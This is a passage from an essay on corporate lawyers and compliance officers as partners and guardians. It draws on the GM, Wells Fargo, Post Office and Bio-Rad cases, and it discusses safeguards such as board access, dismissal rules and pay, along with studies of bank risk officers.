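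GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014), which summarized his findings for the Senate, described engineers who knew that the cars could stall but did not realize that a stall would disable the airbags. They therefore treated stalling as an annoyance and debated whether a fix was worth the money. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch strengthened it without changing the part number, and he later told investigators he had never changed the switch. For years nobody could explain why newer Cobalts had a better record than older ones.

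GM's lawyers began to see the resulting claims in 2006. One group handled safety issues and another product liability suits, and both had members on the committees that decided which cases to settle. Outside law firms then warned GM four times, in October 2010, July 2011, April 2012 and April 2013, that it might face punitive damages, which juries award to punish outrageous conduct. Michael Millikin was general counsel each time. At the hearing printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), he testified that he first learned of the defect in February 2014. He also confirmed that the board had not known about the warnings and that GM had set aside no money for punitive damages.

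Bradley Wendel, a scholar of legal ethics who reviewed the Valukas report for Jotwell, recounts that lawyers asked why there had been no recall and were told that the engineers were "acutely aware" of the issue and doing everything they could. The lawyers accepted this. They could have asked the engineers for a date and gone to Millikin when it passed, and they could have sent him the first punitive damages warning. After the recall, Millikin ordered his staff to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before trial or settlement, with a focus on unresolved engineering questions. The same order in 2010 would probably have brought the problem to him more than three years earlier.

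Some evidence suggests that closeness mattered. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Helps Plaintiffs' Lawyers Build Negligence Case* (2014) highlights a passage in which Valukas describes one in-house lawyer, William Kemp, as widely regarded as GM's most trusted safety lawyer, and says that he knew of the emerging switch problems. Valukas also quotes an email, according to Insurance Journal (2014), in which Kemp did not want the legal staff to be faulted for failing to defend a new launch, a worry that reflects the partner role. Wendel adds that senior managers trusted these lawyers and that some of them ran the committees that decided on recalls. They had the standing that the partner role is supposed to bring, but they didn't use it.

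Wendel's own explanation is different, and I think it fits more of the facts.

He thinks they had slipped into thinking like litigators, who ask what each crash will cost and whether to defend or settle the case. A company's adviser also has to ask whether the next driver is in danger. Even a stern lawyer who had never done an engineer a favor could have settled one case after another in the same way. The split of information made this easier, since the engineers didn't understand their own car and each lawyer saw only some of the claims.

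ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*, an article for in-house lawyers, disputes the charge that GM's in-house lawyers missed an obvious trend. It gives made-up claim counts for one part over seven years (3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10, 12) and points out that a carmaker receives claims about every part it uses. The objection is fair. If claims arrived at random around a steady average, a rise at least that strong would still occur about once in 220 tries, so a company tracking several hundred parts should expect one or two by chance. But GM's own outside lawyers also gave four warnings, which required no statistics to understand.

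The same article is more persuasive on why junior lawyers kept quiet. They feared raising a false alarm, they could feel they had done their duty by telling a committee, and GM was going bankrupt for part of the period. It even suggests that Valukas was too lenient on the senior lawyers, who had become isolated from their staff.

GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior product liability lawyer, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from an association of former federal prosecutors. Mary Barra, the chief executive, said some were dismissed for misconduct or incompetence. Incompetence surely played a part, but it doesn't easily explain why so many experienced lawyers made the same mistake for so long. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up and cleared Barra and Millikin. His law firm already worked for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety's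 *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called the report a whitewash. His account of what junior staff did is probably more reliable than his conclusions about top executives.

### Wells Fargo: what the lawsuits cost

Employees in Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, opened accounts and issued cards that customers had not asked for, because they had to meet sales targets. The bank classified this as a "sales integrity" issue. Its independent directors hired a law firm to investigate, and the resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) records in unusual detail what the in-house lawyers knew.

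| Date | What reached the lawyers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Nearly a whole Colorado branch had cheated in a sales campaign, and some staff had issued debit cards without consent | Advised on the dismissals and joined a task force, which recommended training |
| 2011 | The bank fired 13 Californian employees, who wrote to the chief executive that managers condoned the practice | Three employment lawyers joined a new task force, and lawyers began to see sales pressure as a root cause |
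| 2012–13 | The general counsel, James Strother, received four committee reports of high or rising numbers of cases | Continued to see the problem as staff cheating a bonus scheme |
| October 2013 | Journalists asked about dismissals in Los Angeles, and a deputy briefed Strother | Told the chief risk officer, but not the board |
| May 2015 | The Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank | Managed the lawsuit and helped to brief a board committee |

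Some of the lawyers had identified the cause of the scandal about five years before it became national news. They found it by working alongside the personnel staff who handled the dismissals, as one would expect from the argument from access. They raised concerns about the bank's reputation with the head of their section, but the department failed to tell the board that this might be a pattern of illegal conduct.

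One reason was how they measured the problem. In 2013 the head of the employment section asked what sales integrity cases were costing. Those from the previous year and a half had settled for less than $1 million in total, a small part of the employment litigation bill. That figure made the problem look trivial because it counted only what the bank paid to employees it had fired and left out the customers, most of whom had not sued. In 2020 Wells Fargo paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations into the same practices.

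The clearest missed chance came in May 2015, when the board's risk committee asked for a briefing on the Los Angeles lawsuit. A draft of the briefing said that the bank had dismissed about 1% of the division's regional staff for sales violations in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer questioned the basis for that figure, and somebody removed it during a call between the division and the legal team. None of the participants whom investigators interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, argued that the figure was unreliable, and that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, supported her. The head of internal investigations had defended the data.

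Strother opened the meeting and Tolstedt then spoke. The directors heard that 230 people had lost their jobs after one investigation. The totals for the two years were 1,229 and 1,293, so they heard about roughly one departure in eleven. The committee had asked for the full number, and any lawyer on the call could have insisted on providing it, with a note about its weaknesses. The board learned only in September 2016, from the bank's settlements with the authorities, that about 5,300 people had been dismissed since 2011.

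The law department's failure had less to do with its closeness to the business than with the measure it used and Wells Fargo's general deference toward any division that made money. Executives were told to run a business "like you own it", and even the chief risk officer could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt. A stricter general counsel might have asked harder questions about the four committee reports, but she would still have had to assemble the full picture from personnel, audit and investigations staff, none of whom had done so.

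Russ Anderson's case is a better candidate for erosion. She worked inside the division she was supposed to check, and the directors found that she and Tolstedt kept the dismissal figures from the board. But she also answered to Tolstedt, so she may have acted out of loyalty, fear or obedience, and we cannot tell which from the evidence. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, but the directors thought the two women probably wanted freedom to fix the problem in their own way.

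The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, went further than the directors and brought cases against individuals. In January 2020 it charged five former executives, including Strother, Russ Anderson and the chief auditor, David Julian. Strother settled a year later and paid $3.5 million. In January 2025 the regulator banned Russ Anderson from banking and ordered her to pay $10 million, Julian to pay $7 million, and another audit executive, Paul McLinko, to pay $1.5 million. All three could challenge the orders in a federal appeals court. In these cases the regulator held individuals personally responsible for failing to escalate problems, even if they had never opened a false account.

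The directors were also judging events they had taken part in. They conceded that they should have centralized the risk staff earlier and pressed harder for Tolstedt's removal. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argues that, with minor exceptions, they ignored their own central role. If she is right, they had a motive to stress how little the lawyers and risk staff had told them. That motive gives more reason to doubt their conclusions than their dates and figures.

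### The Post Office: the general counsel outside the room

British prosecutors wrongly charged more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices, with theft and fraud because accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, so its in-house lawyers advised the supposed victim while also acting as prosecutors, who must disclose evidence that could help the defense.

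The public inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, heard evidence that an account of a Horizon bug reached the Post Office's criminal lawyers in October 2010, days before the trial of a subpostmistress named Seema Misra. Misra's defense did not receive it, and she went to prison. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at an outside firm, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Lawyers could have taken that advice straight to the board and told everyone the expert had helped convict. Directors told the inquiry that they had not seen the advice at the time, and the subpostmasters did not get it until 2020.

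Susan Crichton, the Post Office's general counsel in 2013, had helped bring in independent accountants to examine Horizon. When the board discussed their findings that July, she waited outside while the chief executive, Paula Vennells, presented Crichton's paper. Vennells afterward wrote in a note that Crichton had possibly put her integrity as a lawyer above the interests of the business, which is close to a definition of the guardian role. Crichton left later that year. She could have insisted on speaking or sent the directors Clarke's advice herself, but a chief executive who regards professional integrity as a fault is unlikely to reward either.

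Weak authority explains Crichton's part more convincingly than closeness to the business, since a stricter lawyer would also have been left waiting in the corridor, perhaps sooner. The criminal lawyers had spent years treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft, and admitting to a bug would have cast doubt on their own past cases. This resembles the defensive habit at GM, except that the people they prosecuted could go to prison.

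Disciplinary action has been slow. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Two solicitors linked to Post Office scandal charged with misconduct*, reported in June that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had referred two people to a tribunal. Jane MacLeod, general counsel from 2015 to 2019, was the only one who worked in-house. Nick Gould was a law firm partner who had represented Misra when she overturned her conviction in 2021. The regulator says the unproven charges concern conduct after the main events of the scandal, so they will not explain why the prosecutions went on so long, even if the tribunal upholds them. The inquiry had wanted to question MacLeod about the documents the Post Office disclosed and her advice on defending the subpostmasters' lawsuit, but she did not appear.

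The regulator's wider investigations are still open, and legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, may limit what they find. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reported in October on a High Court ruling that the regulator cannot force anyone to hand over privileged material. The regulator has permission to appeal to the Supreme Court. The Post Office only partly waived privilege for the inquiry. The separate regulator for barristers cannot compel individuals to produce any evidence. An advisory board on victims' compensation has warned the government that barristers may escape accountability as a result.

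### Bio-Rad: a general counsel who went to the board

Sanford Wadler had been general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a US maker of medical and research products, for more than twenty years when he reported the company's management to its board. Judge Mark Bennett's 2019 appeals court opinion in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* presents the evidence in the light most favorable to Wadler, as it must after a jury verdict in his favor.

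In 2009 Bio-Rad's auditors found signs of bribery in Vietnam and Thailand. Wadler recommended an outside lawyer, who reported in 2011 that employees had broken US anti-bribery law in those countries and in Russia. In China the lawyer found warning signs, such as very high unexplained commissions, but no improper payments.

Wadler's suspicions about China grew out of a commercial dispute. A company that licensed technology to Bio-Rad audited its sales, and in June 2012 the audit showed that Bio-Rad owed about $30 million in royalties because sales documents were missing, mostly from China. Wadler and a patent lawyer on his staff spent months asking for the documents. When the first complete set arrived that November, the patent lawyer thought it showed bribery. Wadler testified that he told the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, who replied that he was not going to do anything about it.

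As Wadler kept looking, an employee described a scheme in which shipments contained free products beyond the number listed in the paperwork. Wadler obtained about 160 sets of documents, and 30% fitted that description. He also found that distributors in China had signed contracts without the standard anti-bribery terms. On February 8, 2013, he sent the board's audit committee a memo saying that senior managers must have known. He asked for an investigation and for disclosure to the government, as Bio-Rad was about to meet with government officials to discuss the company's "tone at the top".

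The committee properly let Wadler hire a law firm, Davis Polk, to investigate. Its chairman also told Schwartz about the memo. Two days later Schwartz told the head of personnel that Wadler had been acting strangely and might need to go on leave. By March Schwartz had decided to keep Wadler until the company settled with the government. On June 4 Davis Polk reported finding no evidence of any violation in China, and three days later Schwartz fired Wadler. Bio-Rad eventually paid $55 million over the other three countries and nothing over China.

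Bio-Rad argued at trial that Wadler performed poorly, got on badly with management and had written the memo to protect his job. Computer records weakened its case by showing that Schwartz had created a critical performance review about a month after the dismissal, though the review was dated before it. In 2017 the jury found for Wadler on every claim, and the award came to $10.92 million plus interest.

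The appeal court removed $2.96 million of that because the Supreme Court had since decided that the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people who report only inside their company. It also set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley Act verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the anti-bribery statute counted as an SEC rule, and it left the lower court to decide whether to hold a new trial. The court upheld the verdict under California law, so Wadler kept $2.96 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, according to the ABA Journal's *Former general counsel's award of nearly $8M upheld*.

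Wadler's case counts against the simple claim that years of working with executives silence a lawyer. He saw the documents through his work on the royalty dispute, which had nothing to do with policing the company. He then had three things, at least one of which each lawyer in the other cases lacked: evidence he had gathered himself, a conclusion about the whole business in China, and direct access to independent directors. Personal courage, or a poor relationship with Schwartz that left him with less to lose, may have mattered as much.

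He may also have been wrong about China. The law required only that he reasonably believe someone had broken it, and a guardian who waits for certainty will usually speak too late. He raised an alarm on decent evidence, got a proper investigation and lost his job anyway, but Bio-Rad should not be counted as a fraud that a brave lawyer stopped.

### Guardians nobody hears about

Courts and investigators have left good records of these four companies because something went badly wrong at each. If Schwartz had ordered an investigation in November 2012, there would have been no memo, dismissal or trial, and the public would probably not know that Wadler had raised concerns. When a lawyer talks an executive out of a bad plan early, the only trace may be a privileged email that outsiders will never read.

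This makes it impossible to tell from scandals how often guardians fail, and it can make the better kind of guardian look worse. In the earlier invented comparison, the partner stops 33.6% of harmful projects and the outsider stops 14.4%. If 900 companies employ partners, 100 employ outsiders, and each company has one harmful project, about 598 projects get past the partners and 86 get past the outsiders. If all of them become scandals, 87% of the scandals will be at companies with partners. Closeness to the business more than doubles the chance of preventing a disaster in this example, but a reader of the official reports would conclude that it causes disasters.

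The error can also go in the opposite direction. Known scandals may include too few guardians who grew too close to the business, because these guardians may help keep harmful projects out of the news.

Hindsight also distorts how we read the warnings. Investigators at GM and Wells Fargo knew the outcome when they searched tens of millions of documents for signs that somebody should have noticed. A similar search at a company without a scandal would probably also turn up alarming memos about dangers that never materialized. Davis Polk found no violation behind Bio-Rad's Chinese sales records, which looked at least as suspicious as some of the early Cobalt claims. We can't judge how much a warning should have worried a lawyer without knowing how many similar warnings turned out to be harmless.

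A fairer sample would consist of cases chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. Researchers could take every serious concern that employees raised at a few dozen companies in one year, record how closely the responsible lawyer worked with the business, and follow each concern until someone resolved it, buried it or took it to the board. Companies have the necessary records but also strong legal reasons not to share them.

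## Which safeguards keep compliance and risk officers independent?

Structural safeguards are attractive because they should help officers of ordinary courage speak up, whatever tempts them to stay quiet. Wells Fargo, for example, could have changed whom Claudia Russ Anderson reported to without knowing whether loyalty, fear or obedience would one day lead her to keep figures from the board.

### How a compliance chief differs from a general counsel

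A compliance chief's position is weaker than a general counsel's in several ways. One is that a company has more difficulty keeping the compliance chief's memos confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications from a court if their purpose was to get legal advice. The privilege usually covers a general counsel's memo about whether a payment was a bribe, but it usually doesn't cover a compliance chief's memo about the same payment unless a lawyer asked for it to advise the company.

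In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the records of an internal investigation at the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root. The trial judge had ordered the company to hand them over because federal rules and its own compliance program required an investigation whether or not it wanted legal advice. The appeals court held that the privilege applied as long as legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. Some of the investigators weren't lawyers, but the privilege still covered their work because they were working for the company's law department. A compliance department that investigates on its own authority has a much weaker claim to the privilege.

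So an executive with something to confess has a reason to tell the lawyer first. But the lack of privilege gives the compliance chief one advantage. In the hospital case, her email asking whether anyone had told the auditors about the refund could turn up in a later lawsuit, and executives who know this will find the email harder to ignore.

A compliance chief also has no licence to lose. A general counsel who refuses an order can cite Rule 1.13, a professional rule, and the body that enforces it, but a compliance chief has no equivalent. Private bodies offer certificates in compliance, but the job doesn't require one.

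A compliance or risk officer who isn't acting as a lawyer owes no lawyer's duty of confidentiality and may find it easier to go outside the company. The SEC normally excludes compliance staff from its whistleblower rewards, but it makes exceptions, such as when at least 120 days have passed since they reported internally. In 2015 it paid a compliance officer between $1.4 million and $1.6 million under another exception, which covers reports made to prevent serious financial harm to a company or its investors.

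The difference in standing is harder to measure. Treviño and colleagues found that compliance officers have to establish their legitimacy inside companies that hired them to satisfy outsiders. Peregrine and Buchman write in *Managing the General Counsel/Compliance Officer Relationship* that hospitals have traditionally valued compliance officers for their expertise in billing, coding, internal controls, marketing rules and answering government inquiries. That expertise matters a great deal to a hospital, but it is less prestigious and doesn't get compliance officers into merger talks.

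Compliance chiefs can nevertheless be personally liable. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, the former compliance chief of the money transfer company MoneyGram, over failures in its anti-money-laundering program. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. In 2023 a Delaware court ruled, in a case about McDonald's former head of personnel, that a company's officers have a duty to report serious warning signs in their own areas to their superiors or the board. This partly fills the gap left by Rule 1.13 and Part 205, but shareholders have to prove that an officer acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

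A compliance chief can face a penalty for failing to prevent something she had no power to forbid. General counsel have this problem too, but they hold higher rank.

### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

In 2003 Senator Charles Grassley said that Tenet Healthcare had an obvious conflict of interest because its general counsel was also its compliance chief. US health regulators have held a similar view for decades. When Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009 over its marketing of drugs, regulators required its compliance chief to report to the chief executive instead of the general counsel. Lewis Morris, chief counsel of the health department's Office of Inspector General, said he wanted top management to hear both from lawyers, who tell a company whether it can do something, and from compliance officers, who tell it whether it should.

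The office's general guidance of November 2023 goes further. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) says it contains some of the agency's strongest statements on independence. Under the guidance, the compliance chief should report directly to the chief executive or the board. She should not lead the legal or finance departments, report to them, give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does. A role like that of the bank lawyer in Nelson and Nielsen's study, who was both compliance chief and the bank's advocate before its regulators, would conflict with almost all of these recommendations.

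This policy is guidance, and McDermott's *New Board Compliance Guidance Prompts General Counsel Focus*, which discusses an earlier statement of it, points out that no law or regulation stops a compliance chief from reporting to the general counsel. But the National Law Review notes that the agency has also written the separation into its settlement agreements, which companies must follow. According to one consultancy's *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, legal counsel still oversees the compliance officer at 15% of organizations.

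Federal prosecutors are less prescriptive. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) sets out how they should judge a company's program when deciding whether to bring charges and on what terms to settle. The department first published these criteria in 2017, and *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) dates the current general version to September 23, 2024. Prosecutors look for sufficient seniority, resources, and autonomy from management, such as direct access to the board, according to the criteria quoted in ACC Docket's *An Open Letter to the US Department of Justice Criminal Division*. They also ask where compliance sits in the company but don't require a particular answer. The open letter criticizes this vagueness and asks the department to define independence.

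On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced additional guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance*, 2026).

Prosecutors consider a company's compliance program both as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide on charges, so a company can earn credit for a safeguard it adopted after getting caught. This sensibly encourages companies to fix their programs, but it also rewards them for hurriedly creating an impressive compliance position.

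Heineman objects to separating the legal and compliance departments, and Morris's division of labor would give Heineman's question, "is it right?", to someone other than the general counsel. Lawyers who hear that compliance deals with "should" may stop raising it. The two departments also work on the same problems. An anti-bribery program needs lawyers to say what counts as a bribe, and compliance staff to train the sales force and check the payments.

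The law professor Michele DeStefano, in *Creating a Culture of Compliance* (2014), doubts that separating compliance from the legal department produces a better culture. A company can reorganize quickly, but neither it nor its regulator may be able to tell whether anyone behaves differently. The company can also lose some attorney-client privilege, as the Kellogg Brown & Root case suggests, and the two departments may fight over their responsibilities.

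Much of the dispute is about who is likely to be the problem. Suppose an employee reports the hospital refund promise to the hotline, and the chief executive wants to bury it. A compliance chief who reports to the general counsel would take the evidence to a lawyer whom federal rules require to investigate, while one who reports to the chief executive would take it to the person who wants to bury it. But if the general counsel approved the promise and is hiding it, reporting to the chief executive is much safer. The health regulators' advice protects against a compromised lawyer, but it offers little protection against a compromised chief executive when a company follows it by having the compliance chief report to the chief executive rather than the board. A real reporting line to the board protects against both, so it matters more than the choice between the two bosses.

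### Getting past the chief executive to the board

Direct access to the board should keep any one executive from deciding what the directors learn. It worked that way at Bio-Rad, where Sanford Wadler sent his memo straight to the audit committee and got an investigation.

Direct access to the board can exist on paper and still fail in practice. Managers may sit in on the meeting or edit the briefing beforehand, as happened with Wells Fargo's dismissal figures. Directors may repeat what they hear to the chief executive, as Bio-Rad's audit committee chairman did. Prosecutors now ask about some of these problems. BRG's *Insights from the DOJ* lists questions from an earlier version of the criteria, including how often compliance meets the board and whether senior managers are present. JD Supra's *Unpacking the Justice Department's Compliance Remediation Standards (Part I of II)* likewise interprets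 the department as wanting more than a theoretical ability to reach a board committee.

These private meetings also protect the compliance chief better when they are scheduled in advance. If she has to request one, the chief executive will infer that something is wrong, so she will put off asking until she is sure. Regular meetings with the directors, say four times a year, don't raise that suspicion, and she can use them to mention a worry she is still unsure about. The SEC's compliance rule for mutual funds requires a fund's compliance chief to meet separately with its independent directors at least once a year, which is infrequent but does guarantee a regular meeting.

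Access to the board helps only if an officer has recognized a problem to report. A meeting with the board could have helped the Wells Fargo lawyers who saw the cause of the sales scandal early. The general counsel had not connected the evidence and might have told the board that everything was under control.

### Who can dismiss the officer?

An officer who can go to the board may still hesitate to do so if the chief executive can fire her. Some rules therefore take that decision away from management. Under the SEC's mutual fund rule, only the fund's board can remove the compliance chief, and a majority of the independent directors must approve her appointment, pay and removal. In the European Union, a bank can't remove its head of risk without its supervisory board's prior approval.

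The requirement works partly because a chief executive who wants to dismiss a compliance chief has to give directors a reason, and the directors can ask the compliance chief for her side. Earlier versions of the Justice Department's criteria included questions about who hires, pays and fires compliance officers. A JD Supra commentary on those questions concludes that the board should do all three.

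A chief executive who can't dismiss a compliance or risk officer without the board's approval can still push her to resign, which doesn't require it. He can leave vacancies in her department unfilled, stop inviting her to meetings, or give her a grander title and a smaller office. The management company that runs a mutual fund also often pays the fund's compliance chief, so she may worry about her job even while she keeps her title.

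Wadler's case suggests another limit to requiring directors' consent before an officer is fired. If Bio-Rad's chief executive had needed that consent to fire Wadler, he could have shown the directors the outside lawyers' report clearing the China business, and they might well have agreed. A consent rule protects officers best when their concerns turn out to be right. An officer whose reasonable concern proves wrong needs directors who understand that some false alarms are part of the job.

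### Pay that doesn't depend on the answer

If a compliance chief receives 0.1% of a division's profit as a bonus, she loses $40,000 by stopping a contract that would earn the division $40 million. Linking her bonus to the whole company's profit at a rate of 0.01% cuts the loss to $4,000, and a fixed salary removes the loss entirely. In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial regulators, adopted the principle that banks' pay for risk and control staff should not depend on the business areas they oversee.

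Under the same principle, pay should reflect the importance of the job. Morse and colleagues' work on general counsel suggests that high pay and pay tied to results can have different effects. A company can pay a compliance chief well without giving her a financial incentive to approve every deal.

Pay formulas don't remove all of a division's influence over its compliance officer, however. If the division's managers fill in her annual review, they can punish her for an objection by marking her down on "collaboration". Her next job may also depend on what they say about her. A fixed salary removes one temptation to stay quiet, but it gives her no financial reason to work harder at catching problems. She needs some other reason to object, such as professional pride or fear of the regulator.

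### Putting a name against the responsibility

British regulators have tried to create that fear. After the financial crisis, they found it hard to punish senior bankers for failures that had involved many committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, requires a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. The roles it covers include compliance oversight and, in larger firms, chief risk officer. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

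In 2018, for example, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Lawyers at General Motors had accepted similar reassurance from engineers about the ignition switch. Under a regime like the British one, a named person at General Motors would have had a strong reason to ask for a date and evidence.

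Under the regime, a compliance chief needs the regulator's approval and carries personal responsibility, but the Financial Conduct Authority decided in 2019 that a firm's head of legal need not be an approved senior manager for that role. Legal privilege was part of the difficulty, because a lawyer accused of failing to take reasonable steps might need to reveal her advice to defend herself, and the right to reveal it belongs to the client.

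Personal responsibility makes a failure easy to trace to someone, as do the sign-off duties that Morse and colleagues studied, where general counsel seemed to do best. It also shares their weakness. The easiest way for an officer to prove she took reasonable steps is to document them, so a frightened officer may spend her week on paperwork. She may also object to everything, and then people stop telling her things.

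Personal accountability can also fall on the wrong person. If only the compliance chief is held accountable for misconduct, the head of sales may conclude that preventing it is the compliance chief's job alone. The British system reduces this risk by also naming the heads of the business areas. A version that named only the compliance chief would omit the more important part of that system.

### Separating advice from approval

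Another safeguard is to have some people help the business with a plan and others decide whether it goes ahead. Those who decide have not spent three months working on the plan and do not need it to succeed. In the hospital deal, one lawyer could negotiate the contract and a second, who had no part in the sale, could check that it contained every promise made to the customer.

The experiments on bias support this arrangement, because a fresh reader has not spent weeks arguing for the deal. Health regulators apply the same idea to compliance chiefs. Their 2023 guidance, as quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights, says compliance chiefs should be independent of other duties that might impair their ability to raise risks, and somewhat separate from the organization's everyday work.

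The obvious drawback is that the approver knows less than the adviser. For example, the adviser may have heard the head of sales mention a refund, while the approver has only the file, which the adviser helped write. If the file omits the refund, the approver will unknowingly approve a misleading contract. Approvers therefore need the right to see original records and question junior staff.

Both people may also be less careful, the adviser because they think someone will catch anything dangerous later, and the approver because they think an experienced colleague has already checked it. And if both report to the same general counsel, whose bonus depends on closing the deal, the general counsel's opinion is the only one that counts, even though two people sign off.

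### Banks with stronger risk managers

Most of these arguments rest on reasoning and a few cases. The best measurements come from banks, which must publish a lot about themselves and were severely tested in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at 72 large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if:

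- it had a chief risk officer
- that officer was a senior executive
- the officer was among the five best-paid people in the company
- the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's
- the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience
- that committee met often

The researchers then measured each bank's tail risk, which is the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days). During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

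The risk management came before the losses, so banks can't have improved it in response to them. But cautious directors might both pay a risk officer well and avoid reckless lending, in which case the results would reflect the directors' caution rather than the officer's work. The index also combines six things, so a board can't use it to decide which one to copy. Four of the six are about the officer's existence, rank and pay, and none directly records whether the officer ever stopped anything.

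In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The first group had better share returns and return on equity during the financial crisis, in 2007 and 2008. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

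This is encouraging for advocates of board access, but the evidence comes from a single crisis, in which caution helped. During the boom before it, the same caution could have looked like a failure to keep up with competitors, and directors judging their risk officer in 2005 would not have known the results from 2008.

### Controllers with two masters

Victor Maas and Michal Matějka studied business-unit controllers, whose position is unusually close to that of a partner and guardian. A controller is the senior accountant in one division of a company. She helps the division's managers make decisions and must also give head office accurate figures on their performance.

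Suppose the division expects to earn $12 million next year. Its manager wants to forecast $10 million so the target will be easy to beat. The controller knows the real number because the manager trusts her and she helped work it out. Head office wants that number from her.

The standard advice is to strengthen a business unit controller's tie to head office by having head office direct her work, assess her and decide on her promotion. In *Balancing the Dual Responsibilities of Business Unit Controllers* (2009), Maas and Matějka tested this idea with interviews and a survey of 134 controllers. A stronger emphasis on duties to head office was associated with more conflict between those duties and the controllers' duties to their business units, and with more uncertainty about what people expected of them. That conflict and uncertainty were in turn associated with more misreporting, which the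 stronger tie is meant to prevent.

A plausible explanation is that the controller still sits beside the division's manager, needs the manager's information, and will see the manager at lunch after sending in the higher forecast. Head office has given her more to lose by pleasing the manager, but she has just as much to lose as before by upsetting them. A smaller lie, such as submitting $11 million, may feel to her like a fair compromise.

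The survey's evidence is limited because controllers described their own situations at one point in time, and because it links head office's emphasis to misreporting only through how conflicted they felt. Head offices may also tighten control over divisions that already produce dubious figures, in which case misreporting would have caused the emphasis. The study doesn't show that reporting to head office is a mistake. All these controllers kept their local duties, so the results offer little evidence about what would happen if a company removed those duties.

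Even so, it is a serious warning against the easiest reform, which is to tell an officer to be stricter and change nothing else. A compliance chief with a new reporting line to the board will still need answers from the managers she reviews. If the company wants her to use that line, it has to make those answers harder to withhold, for example by giving her direct access to records, or relieve her of some of her work as a business partner.

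### The banks that appointed risk chiefs and took more risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin tested whether a company becomes safer when it creates a senior post for safety. They followed about 150 large US banks from 1995 to 2010, when many of them appointed a chief risk officer. Banks that did so went on to hold more new, complex derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.

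They offer two explanations. The first is that many of the new officers saw their job as getting the best return for the risk taken, with shareholder value as the goal, and believed that derivatives were good tools for this. They used their expertise to expand the use of derivatives. In the terms used for lawyers, they were guardians by role but already had a partner's outlook when they took the job.

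The second explanation, moral licensing, does not require such an officer. Psychologists use the term for the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterward. Pernell and colleagues suggest that organizations can behave similarly, so that once a bank has appointed someone to watch risk, its trading desk managers watch it less themselves.

An invented example shows how this could happen, and how the study can be consistent with Ellul and Yerramilli's more favorable results. Suppose that traders think of 100 dangerous trades a year and, with nobody else checking, drop 30 as too risky, so the bank makes 70. After the bank appoints a risk chief, the traders relax and drop only 10, leaving 90 for the new officer to consider. An officer who blocks 15% of those lets through about 77, more than before, while one who blocks 40% lets through 54. The break-even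 point is about 22%, so the same appointment can make a bank safer or more dangerous depending on how much power the officer has. Ellul and Yerramilli's index gives a bank only part of its score for having a risk chief, and the rest for things like the officer's rank and an active committee.

The evidence has gaps. A bank that planned to expand in derivatives had good reason to hire a risk expert first, so the plan may explain both the hire and the holdings. Derivatives can also reduce risk, since a bank can use them to insure against loans going bad. Nobody measured what the traders were thinking. The moral licensing explanation is also shaky, because a 2014 attempt to repeat a well-known experiment on the effect didn't find it. The first explanation, about what risk officers believed, doesn't depend on moral licensing.

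Boards should still take the result seriously, because it contradicts what regulators and companies tend to assume after a scandal. Appointing an officer is quick and visible, and it may persuade people inside the company that someone else is now handling the problem.

### Nvidia's missing compliance chief

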